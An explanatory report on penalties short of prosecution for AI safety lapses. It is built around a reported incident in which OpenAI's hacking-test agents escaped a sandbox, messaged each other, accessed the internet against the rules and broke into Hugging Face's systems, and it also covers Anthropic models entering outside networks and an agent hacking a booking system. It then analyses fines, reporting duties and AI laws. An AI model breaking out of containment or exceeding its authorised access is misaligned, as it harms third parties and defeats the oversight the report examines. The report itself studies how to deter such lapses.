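# Graduated Non-Criminal Sanctions for AI Safety Lapses by Developers and Deployers

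## What graduated non-criminal sanctions are and whom they reach

Graduated non-criminal sanctions are penalties short of prosecution for people and organizations that break a safety rule or fail to take proper care. The penalties get heavier as lapses become more serious or more frequent. In AI, they concern developers (organizations that train AI models) and deployers (organizations and professionals that use AI systems in their work or services). Doctors, engineers and stockbrokers have worked under similar penalties for decades, but they are mostly new for AI companies.

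### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards, since testers learn little about a model's skill if it refuses to attack anything. To keep the test safe, it used a sandbox, a test environment with no direct internet connection. The models escaped the sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) called the episode "an unprecedented cyber incident".

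METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that studied the episode at OpenAI's request, counted about 700 participating agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Despite that number, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists only unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and the company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

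OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had noticed and stopped the intrusion. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to check whether the attack had touched OpenAI's data. One of OpenAI's security alerts went off on July 19, its staff traced the attack to their own agents on July 20, and the company disclosed this publicly on July 21. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges instead that OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control.

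OpenAI admitted more on August 26, in a technical report and a summary of it, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). As early as late May, one of its teams had seen an agent passing messages and agents breaking the rules by accessing the internet. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to the same messaging, but the on-call staff let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted this decision from the technical report. OpenAI also had monitors that scan a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. It now estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

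OpenAI worded its main admission differently in the two documents. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the summary, that they "should have". The company admits a missed chance in the first version and comes close to admitting that it fell short of a duty in the second.

OpenAI tested something it knew to be dangerous, in containment that failed, and missed several warnings. It also meant no harm, disclosed the incident within about a day of discovering it, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Prosecution seems too harsh for a mistake, and a conviction would be hard to win. Doing nothing would give the next company little reason to monitor its tests more closely. The pause doesn't settle what should happen to OpenAI, because it was voluntary.

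### Five tools

Between doing nothing and prosecuting someone there are five main tools, here in rough order of severity.

| Tool | What it involves | Who imposes it | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal discipline | Warning, retraining, loss of duties, dismissal | The employer | An employee |
| Reporting duty | Telling an authority about certain events by a deadline | A legislature or regulator | Usually a firm |
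| Fine (civil penalty) | Money paid to the state, without a criminal conviction | A regulator, or a court at the request of a regulator or attorney general | A firm or a person |
| Loss of certificate | Suspension or withdrawal of a statement that a product or organization meets a standard | The outside body that issued it | Usually a firm |
| Loss of license | Suspension or withdrawal of legal permission to do the work | A licensing authority, such as a medical board | A person or a firm |

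The order is rough because the same sanction affects some people and companies more than others. Dismissal can end a career, while a modest fine may have little effect on a large company.

Internal discipline is the quickest of the five, since an employer needs no new law to use it. It is also the hardest for outsiders to judge, because the employer holds most of the evidence and the same act could be discipline for carelessness or punishment for raising the alarm about it. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said the employees had mishandled sensitive information, while the employees said the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers.

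Reporting duties belong on the list of sanctions, though reporting an accident is not in itself a punishment. Reporting takes staff time and exposes the firm to public scrutiny, and a firm that fails to report commits a second lapse, for which a regulator can fine it. Voluntary disclosure lacks this enforcement, so no authority can penalize a firm for leaving something out. In September OpenAI published six accounts of unexpected or worrying model behavior, together with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out what it will disclose in future. That is more than the public had before, but OpenAI wrote the criteria itself. Legal duties can also miss incidents. California officials said that the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* from the research organization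 GovAI, though OpenAI did notify the EU. GovAI wants reporting duties to cover near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. It also proposes trying out safe harbors, which promise reduced or no penalties to those who report promptly and in good faith.

A firm that loses a certificate may keep operating, and the loss hurts it only to the extent that customers, insurers or regulators insist on the certificate. Losing a license forces a firm or person to stop, which makes the license the strongest of the five tools, but only where the law requires one. A doctor who relies on an AI system for a diagnosis has a license that can be revoked, but the people who trained the system usually don't.

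### Individuals and firms, developers and deployers

After a self-driving car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver, who investigators found had been distracted by a streaming device, but declined to charge the car company or its engineers. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers on criminal liability, treats the case as a sign of how hard it is to hold the makers of autonomous technology criminally responsible. Milder sanctions could also miss the makers, because blame tends to fall on the person closest to the harm.

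In the Hugging Face incident, a sanction on individuals would fall on the staff on call on June 27. Penalizing them would be simple but probably a mistake, because different people designed the test, decided which monitors would run on it, and restarted testing in early July after a security scare. OpenAI wrote that the leaders who handled that scare did not know how much the agents' messaging mattered. A sanction on the firm reaches the people who set budgets, staffing and deadlines. But shareholders may pay for it while nobody inside the firm feels any effect, so most professions sanction both individuals and firms.

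Disciplining individuals also requires a clear division of duties. OpenAI has since said it is writing clearer rules on who must respond to an alert and who may stop a test or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An engineer who ignores that instruction has broken a rule, but it is much harder to say which rule the on-call staff broke in June.

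The incident involved only a developer, since OpenAI was running its own models in its own tests, but usually there are more parties. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class; the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. The user, the firm that supplied the agent and the developer of the underlying model could each blame the others, but none of them can shift liability to the agent. AI agents are not legal persons anywhere, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, so the law attributes their acts to the people or companies behind them.

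More than one party can be liable for the same act. In 2024 a California court let a discrimination case proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, reasoning that both Workday and the employers using the software could be directly liable. By the same logic, a regulator could penalize a developer for testing a model badly and a deployer for using that model in a setting it was unsuited to.

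### Error, negligence and recklessness

How severe a sanction should be depends a good deal on the state of mind behind the lapse.

An honest error is a failure that happens despite reasonable care. OpenAI says that it had tested its sandbox and that the models escaped through previously unknown flaws. Taken alone, the first such escape looks like an honest error, but California's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Both can be right, because nobody foresaw that particular flaw, but OpenAI was testing the models' skill at finding flaws and could reasonably have expected them to find one.

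Negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable person or firm in the same position would take. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that its own models had entered the systems of three organizations during tests. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left some test environments connected. It mentions no ingenious escape. Someone could have checked the connection beforehand, which makes this a better candidate for negligence than the first escape at OpenAI. Whether it was negligent depends on the standard of care, which courts and regulators usually base on accepted professional practice. That standard can rise, and a lab that makes Anthropic's mistake next year will have less of an excuse. In the Independent Tribune's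 *When AI goes rogue*, legal experts say that if such break-ins become more frequent, it could become easier to argue that a company should have foreseen them.

Recklessness is knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, think there is a plausible case for recklessness where a company switches off safeguards on a highly capable model and runs it in an environment connected to outside networks. Those facts alone seem insufficient, because testers remove safeguards to measure what a model can do at its most dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately disabled such safeguards and enabled internet access in a test of its own, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The protections testers use instead, and how they respond when those protections start to fail, matter more.

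The alert of June 27 is therefore the more awkward fact for OpenAI. If the staff on call understood that agents were moving through the network and let the test run anyway, their decision begins to look reckless. If they misread the alert, it was negligence at most, and perhaps an honest misjudgment. An outsider can tell which happened only from records made at the time. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision about safeguards before making it because a written risk assessment can be a good defense, but such a document can also be good evidence against the company.

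Negligence alone is usually not a crime. Prosecutors usually have to prove that a defendant acted knowingly or willfully, as Just Security explains, though for some offenses recklessness or criminal negligence is enough. Even then, they often lose. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, arguing that executives knew of the design flaw and left it alone to save money, but the jury acquitted the company.

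The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. Even this recklessness provision requires intentional access, and no person at OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's computers. Cohen and colleagues cite the 1991 appeal of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across university and military networks, but Morris meant his program to enter other people's machines. No court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system breaks in. In Britain, Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* points to a possible gap in the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which may not cover the negligent or reckless release of a harmful system. Until courts or legislatures settle these points, non-criminal sanctions will have to deal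 with nearly all negligence and a fair amount of recklessness.

### Why damages suits are something else

Victims can sue, and a large award may hurt a company more than any fine. But the victim decides whether to sue and receives the money, and the award normally depends on the victim's loss. A company therefore owes no damages for a gross lapse that happens to injure nobody, though a regulator can fine it for the lapse itself if the law allows.

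Unlike a public authority, a victim may also have a relationship with the developer to protect. In OpenAI's July statement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a restricted program for cyber defenders.

Those who do sue for negligence would most likely have to show that the lab failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. Some people would drop that requirement and hold companies strictly liable for whatever their AI agents do, however careful the companies were. Private suits and sanctions can also overlap. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describes a private suit seeking a court order against future hacking, which a regulator might also request. OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

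### What any sanction needs

Enforcing a sanction requires five things: a rule, a way to detect breaches, a way to attribute them, a penalty worth avoiding, and a body with the power to impose it. A speeding fine meets all five requirements. The rule is the posted speed limit. A camera detects the breach, and the license plate identifies the car and, through the register, its owner. Most drivers want to avoid the fine, and for those rich enough to ignore it, many places add points that can make them lose their license. The police and the courts have the power to impose these penalties.

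If one condition is missing, the others are of little use. Drivers can ignore a speed limit on a road without cameras or patrols, and a camera's photograph cannot be used to trace a speeding driver through false plates.

AI agents carry nothing like a license plate to show whose they are. Detection also failed at two of the three organizations that Anthropic's models entered, which noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Hugging Face did notice the attack on it and had a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, but when it announced the attack, it still did not know whose agents had carried it out.

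## What economic and regulatory theory predicts

Fines deter less when lapses are less likely to be detected. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats offenders as people who weigh what they stand to gain against what they stand to lose. A company that expects the regulator to catch half of all lapses will therefore count a fine at half its face value.

### When a fine deters

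A fine deters a company that cares only about money if pF is greater than G, where F is the fine, G is what the company gains from the lapse, and p is the probability that the regulator detects the lapse and successfully enforces the fine.

Suppose that p is 0.5 and the law caps fines at $1 million. The expected fine is then at most $500,000, so a company that saves more than that by skipping a precaution can expect to profit. If the cap is instead 3% of annual sales, a firm with $20 billion in sales risks a fine of up to $600 million, and the law can deter it from skipping precautions to save up to $300 million. For this firm, $500,000 is about 13 minutes of sales, and $300 million is about five and a half days. Current AI laws contain caps of both kinds.

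The gain from an AI safety lapse is often time. Monitoring a test takes staff and computing power, and stopping one can delay a product. If the firm values a week's head start over its rivals at $10 million, the fixed cap cannot deter it even if the regulator catches every lapse. The percentage cap would still deter it if the regulator caught only one lapse in fifty, because the expected fine would be $12 million. Both calculations overstate deterrence, since they assume that the regulator always imposes the maximum.

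Raising F costs the state almost nothing, while raising p takes inspectors, so Becker's condition seems to favor huge fines and few inspections. But an inspector who thinks a heavy fine has scared companies into complying will check less. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes this "paradox of penalties" in inspection games, which are models where the inspector also decides whether checking is worth the effort. The paper applies it to AI models that learn to check one another's work, but an understaffed agency is in much the same position. The two sides settle where p equals G/F, which leaves the company indifferent between complying and violating. With a gain of $300 million and a fine of $600 million, p is 0.5. If the legislature doubles the fine, p falls to 0.25 and the expected fine is still $300 million. A law that fixes how often inspectors must visit would stop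 p from falling.

A company that gets caught may lose customers or face lawsuits as well as pay a fine. If p is the probability of being caught, F is the fine and L is the other losses, the company will comply when compliance costs less than p(F + L). Better detection has the further advantage of increasing the expected loss from both F and L, while a higher fine raises only F. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses this formula to argue that regulators should care more about detection than about the size of the fine.

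It also calculates what audits can achieve if an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 safeguards and spots a fault in a checked safeguard 80% of the time. The chance of finding any particular fault is 8/20 × 0.8, or 32%, in one audit and about 69% over three yearly audits. Under the $1 million cap, the expected fine would be $320,000 with one audit and $686,000 with three. The three-year figure overstates what audits achieve, though, because the company may have had two years of savings before anyone finds the fault.

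### Harm that no company could pay for

An expected fine slightly above what a company gains from a lapse is enough to deter it, but regulators rarely know the gain. The textbook alternative is to set the fine at the harm divided by p, the probability that the company is fined, so that the expected fine equals the harm. If a lapse does $1 billion of harm and p is 0.5, the fine should be $2 billion. For a large enough accident, no company could pay the resulting fine.

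Society can let victims sue after an accident, or it can set safety rules in advance. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argues that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

AI developers know their models better than any agency does, which favors lawsuits over regulation. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, argued that regulation fails to reduce risk by the right amount because the regulator lacks knowledge. Lawsuits probably also cost less to run, since courts have work only after an accident, while inspectors must be paid every year. But a victim of an AI agent may not know whom to sue, as Hugging Face at first did not, and the harm could far exceed the developer's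 assets, both of which favor regulation.

Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" if it cannot pay its full liability. Shavell (1986) noted in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that companies, as well as individuals, can be judgment proof. Shavell (2005) later modeled such parties and found that they take too little care and engage in the dangerous activity too often. The model covers individuals, but Shavell expected many of its conclusions to apply to firms.

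Suppose a lab has $30 billion in assets and a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that does $300 billion of harm. The expected harm is $300 million a year, but the lab can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is $30 million a year. A precaution that costs $100 million a year and removes the risk would therefore be worthwhile for society but not for the lab. The prospect of an additional fine after an accident would not change the lab's incentive, because the victims' claims would already have taken all its assets.

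A regulator can avoid this problem by fining the lab for skipping the precaution, before any accident happens. With p at 0.5, the fine has to exceed $200 million, which the lab can pay. For catastrophic AI harm, this is probably the best economic argument for punishing the lapse instead of waiting for the damage, since the worst disasters might leave no working court to hear a claim.

Shavell also considered requiring anyone who engages in a dangerous activity to hold a minimum amount of assets. A minimum equal to the harm in this example would exclude even the $30 billion lab.

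Fining the lapse, however, brings back the knowledge problem, because the regulator must know which precautions to demand and from whom. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models two firms in a development chain with a legal minimum for safety. In the model, a weak minimum can leave the final product less safe than no minimum, and the two firms do best when the rules cover both. Regulating only deployers or only developers could therefore make things worse.

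### Why a firm that reports should pay less

A regulator that knows less than the company about its lapses can give it a reason to report them. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds self-reporting to the standard model of enforcement. A company that stays silent about a lapse faces an expected fine of pF, the probability of detection times the fine, while one that reports pays a known amount. The company will report if that amount is no higher than pF. If the regulator sets the fine for reporting at pF, or a dollar lower so that the company prefers to report, a lapse costs the company about as much as before, and deterrence is maintained.

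For the firm with $20 billion in turnover, F is $600 million and p is 0.5, so silence costs $300 million on average.

| Fine for a firm that reports | What a firm that cares only about money does | Lapses the law deters |
|---|---|---|
| $600 million | Stays silent | Those that gain less than $300 million |
| Just under $300 million | Reports | Those that gain less than about $300 million |
| Nothing | Reports | None |

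Fining a firm in full after it reports a lapse encourages silence, because the firm saves an average of $300 million by not reporting. Complete forgiveness would let a firm skip a precaution on purpose, keep the savings and then report without being fined. Forgiveness does less damage after an honest error or a near miss, since the firm took no deliberate shortcut to profit from. Under the $1 million cap, the reporting firm's fine would have to be just under $500,000.

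Kaplow and Shavell found two benefits in having violators report themselves. The state saves money because it does not have to look for those who report, and they face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

Publicity makes reporting less attractive. A silent company suffers the other losses, L, only if someone catches it, but a company whose report becomes public suffers them for certain. If L is $200 million, staying silent costs $400 million on average, so the regulator has to cut the reporter's fine to $200 million for reporting to cost no more than silence. If L is above $600 million, the company will stay silent even if reporting carries no fine. Under the $1 million cap, it will do so once L exceeds $1 million, which a large developer could spend on lawyers alone. A low cap therefore discourages reporting as well as weakening deterrence. Regulators could counter this by keeping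 reports confidential or by adding a separate, larger fine for failing to report.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, reports that in cyber insurance, investigators' findings are kept confidential so that they cannot be used as evidence of negligence. It recommends that governments make it easy to send voluntary, anonymized reports to an incident database.

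A discount for reporting also needs a deadline. Without one, a company can wait to see whether anyone notices and claim the discount only when discovery looks certain. The safe harbor in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would cover companies that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. It would exclude certain serious or bad-faith cases. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that reporting systems may work better with safe harbors or other incentives, and raises the option of making reports mandatory for developers and voluntary for downstream users.

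A penalty discount for self-reporting cannot lead a company to report a problem it hasn't noticed. OpenAI, for example, could not have reported the attack on Hugging Face until it knew that its own agents were behind it.

### The enforcement pyramid

Becker's model assumes that a company cares only about money. John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, interviewed executives and observed regulators in several industries, and found that motives varied. Some nursing homes made expensive improvements because the law required them, even where inspectors never took anyone to court. Others took advantage of any leniency. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) concluded in *Responsive Regulation* that regulators who relied only on threats would alienate conscientious managers, while those who relied only on trust would encourage cynical ones to cheat.

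An inspector often cannot tell in advance whether a manager is conscientious or cynical, and the same manager may change from month to month. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommend tit for tat, a strategy from game theory. The regulator cooperates at first, punishes a company that cheats, and forgives it once it reforms.

They arranged the possible responses as a pyramid, with the mildest and most frequent at the bottom. Suppose that developers need a license to run hacking tests and must monitor them, and that an inspector finds a test running without monitors. The inspector starts with persuasion, explaining the danger and agreeing on a date for putting it right. If the developer misses the date, the agency sends a formal warning. If that fails too, it imposes a fine. A developer that pays the fine and carries on as before faces a suspension of its license to run such tests, and if it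 still refuses to comply, the agency revokes the license for good. (The original pyramid also had criminal prosecution, between the fine and the suspension.)

Without the more severe sanctions, a company has good reason to ignore the milder ones. Ayres and Braithwaite cite work by Langbein and Kerwin showing that a company can gain by delaying and bargaining even when complying would cost less than the penalty. Delay stops benefiting the company only if penalties rise while it holds out.

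The most severe sanction can be a stronger threat than a fine, even when it is unlikely to be used. A 30-day suspension of its whole business would cost the illustrative firm about $1.6 billion in sales. If ignoring a warning carries even a 5% chance of ending in such a suspension, the firm's expected loss is about $80 million in sales. With p at 0.5, the expected loss from a fine at the $1 million cap is only $500,000. But if the firm is sure that the agency would never suspend it, the threat of suspension will not deter it.

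A credible threat also reassures companies that are willing to comply but don't want to lose out to cheats. Chester Bowles, drawing on US price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The remaining 75% would probably obey, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible. Those figures are an official's impression and shouldn't be applied to AI, but the reasoning fits an industry in which each developer worries that its rivals are skimping on safety.

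A severe sanction works badly when a regulator has no milder ones to use first. An agency that can only take a television station off the air can hardly do so over a minor breach, and the station knows that. Small fines are also ineffective if nothing heavier can follow. Ayres and Braithwaite criticized the US workplace safety agency for "flea-bite fines", which annoyed companies without frightening them.

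Some agencies bluff. British water pollution inspectors, whose cases led to trivial fines, exaggerated the consequences of prosecution and played on the shame of appearing in court. Bluffing would be risky against an AI developer with good lawyers, who could easily look up the actual penalties.

In a study of 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite and colleagues found a group that hardly ever used its enormous powers. That pattern fits the pyramid, but the data could not show whether these agencies achieved their goals. An agency may never shut anyone down because its threats work or because it has given up. In *Minimally Sufficient Deterrence* (2018), Braithwaite later warned that very harsh and very lenient deterrence are both dangerous.

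### Objections to the pyramid

Starting at the bottom of the enforcement pyramid is a bad idea for some risks. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, point out that if a catastrophe is possible, the regulator may have to go straight to the upper steps. A developer that publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies after receiving a warning letter. A regulator can choose the starting step according to the possible harm, but then it has fewer chances to learn which companies would have cooperated after a milder sanction.

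Cooperation can also lead to regulatory capture, in which inspectors who deal with the same companies for years start to serve the industry they oversee. Agencies can limit inspectors' discretion or rotate staff, but both measures make it harder to build the trust that persuasion relies on. Ayres and Braithwaite propose "tripartism", which gives public interest groups the power to take part in regulation alongside the agency and the company. They acknowledge that their case for it is purely theoretical. For AI, the third party would need technical skill and a legal right to see the evidence. METR and Redwood Research had the skill to study the Hugging Face incident, but they did so at OpenAI's request.

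Tit for tat works best when the two sides expect to meet again. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion fails with a profit-seeking company that the regulator will never see again, but reply that most regulation involves continuing relationships and that the state can realistically punish first only for the most serious offenses. This reply applies well to frontier developers, since there are few of them and an agency could meet each one every month. But an AI regulator might deal with a particular hospital or law firm only once, so the pyramid makes more sense for such deployers if a body that already oversees them, such as a medical board, applies it.

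Revoking a large developer's license, the top step, may be too disruptive to use. It could cut off hospitals, banks and offices that depend on the developer's models, and the developer would know that the regulator was aware of this. The usual remedy is to add less severe sanctions below the top step. A regulator could suspend one test program or one training run and leave existing products alone. OpenAI's voluntary training pause did not put it out of business, so a narrow suspension need not ruin a company.

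Baldwin and Black raise two further doubts that are harder to answer. An agency that has punished a company may struggle to return to friendly persuasion, and competition often influences companies more than regulators do. The second problem could be serious in AI, where a developer may fear a rival's next model more than a fine.

They also complain that theories of enforcement offer too little guidance on how to find violations. British fisheries inspectors could check only a very small proportion of boats and landings, so the authorities relied on crews to report their own catches. The crews underreported them extensively. Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts this underreporting, because a violator who stays silent faces almost no expected penalty when the probability of detection is close to zero.

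### What the models cannot show

Models of AI regulation often assume that enforcement works. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), simulated developers choose between safe and unsafe systems, and stronger punishment makes safe development more attractive in the long run. This result follows almost directly from the setup, because punishment is modeled as a lower payoff for unsafe systems and the regulator makes no decisions. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that audits and fines increase spending on safety but reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI. It assumes perfect enforcement, so it leaves out the difficulty regulators face in enforcing the rules.

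Some researchers simulate companies with language models. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), AI agents set prices while another model fined them for collusion. The fines generally came to a few percent of profits and had little effect. They may have been too small, as Becker's condition would suggest, and company executives might respond differently from AI agents.

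Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated an AI market with a regulator that can move from voluntary commitments through audits to sanctions. They chose the effect of each step themselves. An audit, for example, makes a developer's research 15% less efficient for three rounds. They also used the same regulator in every reported run and studied benchmark secrecy instead. Their results therefore give no evidence on whether graduated sanctions make developers more careful.

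Better models would still need real values for G and p. Developers might be able to estimate G, what they save by skipping a precaution, but have little reason to tell a regulator. To estimate p, someone would have to know how many lapses nobody has found. Before Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins, an outsider counting known incidents would have missed at least the two that the victims had not noticed.

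## What AI laws say: fines and incident reporting duties

A law can require companies to tell a regulator about lapses that no inspector would find. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed such laws for AI developers, and each sets fines for failing to report.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which its legislators largely modeled on the other two, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

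The EU's AI Act is much broader and contains two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train. Article 73 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 101 sets the fines for breaching the first duty, and Article 99 covers the second.

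| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models (Articles 55 and 101) | EU AI Act, high-risk systems (Articles 73 and 99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model | As in California | As in California | Developers of models with systemic risk | Developers of high-risk systems |
| What they must report | "Critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or catastrophic harm | As in California | As in California | "Serious incidents", such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure | "Serious incidents" |
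| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 10 days for a death |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same, for most breaches |
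| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general, with the state's emergency management agency | European Commission, through its AI Office | National authorities |
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Originally August 2026, now probably December 2027 |

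The start date for Article 73 is uncertain. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gave it as August 2026. But some deployers of high-risk systems must also assess effects on fundamental rights, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that this duty now starts on December 2, 2027. Article 73 applies to the same category of high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before then.

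In the three states, the duty to report covers more developers than the fine does. Every developer above the computing threshold must report, but the attorney general can seek the penalty only from a "large" developer, defined as one with annual revenue above $500 million. A startup with a powerful model and few sales could fail to report without risking that penalty. The threshold is also based on computing power rather than what a model can do, so a developer that trains an equally dangerous model with less computing power than the threshold has no duty to report.

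None of the state laws requires a hospital or law firm that only uses AI to report anything. In Europe, Article 73 puts the reporting duty on the company that develops a high-risk system and sells it under its own name, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance* explains. Article 26 requires deployers to inform that company and the authorities of any serious incident they notice.

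The European cap is €15 million for companies with turnover up to €500 million and 3% of turnover above that, so the percentage applies to nearly every developer that the American states would call large. For a company with turnover of €500 million, the European maximum is about fifteen times California's, and it rises with turnover.

California's cap applies to each violation, but the penalty clause, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, doesn't explain how to count violations. If a developer runs 20 tests without the monitoring it promised, the attorney general could argue for 20 violations and a cap of $20 million, while the developer would argue for a single violation.

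### Fines for breaking one's own rules

SB 53 sets almost no technical safety standards. A large developer must write its own safety framework, explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it will do about them. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, protects unreleased models from theft, responds to incidents, and manages risks from models it uses only internally. The developer must publish the framework, review it every year and comply with it. If it doesn't comply, the attorney general can sue for a penalty.

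Suppose a developer's framework promises that staff will pause a hacking test whenever a monitor detects agents communicating without permission. If an alert goes off and staff let the test continue, the developer has broken its framework and could owe up to $1 million, even if the agents harm nobody. This kind of fine applies before a disaster, while the developer can still pay, and it leaves the choice of precautions to the company that knows the model best.

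*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the state trusts developers to design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies then check what developers tell them. The report also presents the law as a way of gathering evidence, since legislating too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks.

The drawback is that a vague promise is harder to break. A developer that promises to monitor every hacking test breaks its framework when it misses one, but if it had promised only "appropriate" monitoring, it could argue that it had good reasons for the lapse. A careful lawyer would therefore recommend the vaguer wording. SB 53 limits this a little by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it excuses those a developer made reasonably and in good faith.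 A developer can also weaken its promises later, but if the change to its framework is material, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles the ten topics, while California requires only a description of the developer's approach. The words "in detail" could matter in court, but a judge would have to decide how much detail is enough.

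Someone also has to notice when a developer breaks its framework. California relies largely on what developers disclose and on employees, whom the law protects if they report a breach. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor to judge whether it has substantially complied. The auditor can see unredacted documents, must describe any material deviation and cannot have a financial interest in the developer. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, but cannot make the fee depend on the findings. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the audit report and send it to the attorney general.

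An earlier version of California's SB 53 also required independent audits, starting in 2030. Legislators dropped that requirement to meet opponents' concerns. For the same reason, they narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, lists these changes.

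Even the original cap would only just have offset a week's head start worth $10 million, and only if the developer was certain to pay the full fine. Losing the audits may have mattered more, because audits would have made lapses more likely to be detected.

### Steps between a warning and the maximum fine

The AI Act comes closest to the enforcement pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. The Commission can start by asking the developer of a general-purpose model for documents and information, then evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a problem, it can ask the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before asking for any of these measures, it may open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

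Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer at each stage for breaking the rules, giving misleading answers, refusing access to its model or ignoring a request to fix it. It can do so only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently, so an honest error should not lead to a fine. The Commission must also consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

The Commission has so far used mainly the lower steps, asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their incidents. Uuk describes an open letter urging EU leaders to follow those requests with the remaining steps, up to fines and removal from the market. Its signatories also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify those declarations. Removing a model from the market would do little about a dangerous test inside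 a developer's own laboratory, where the Hugging Face attack began.

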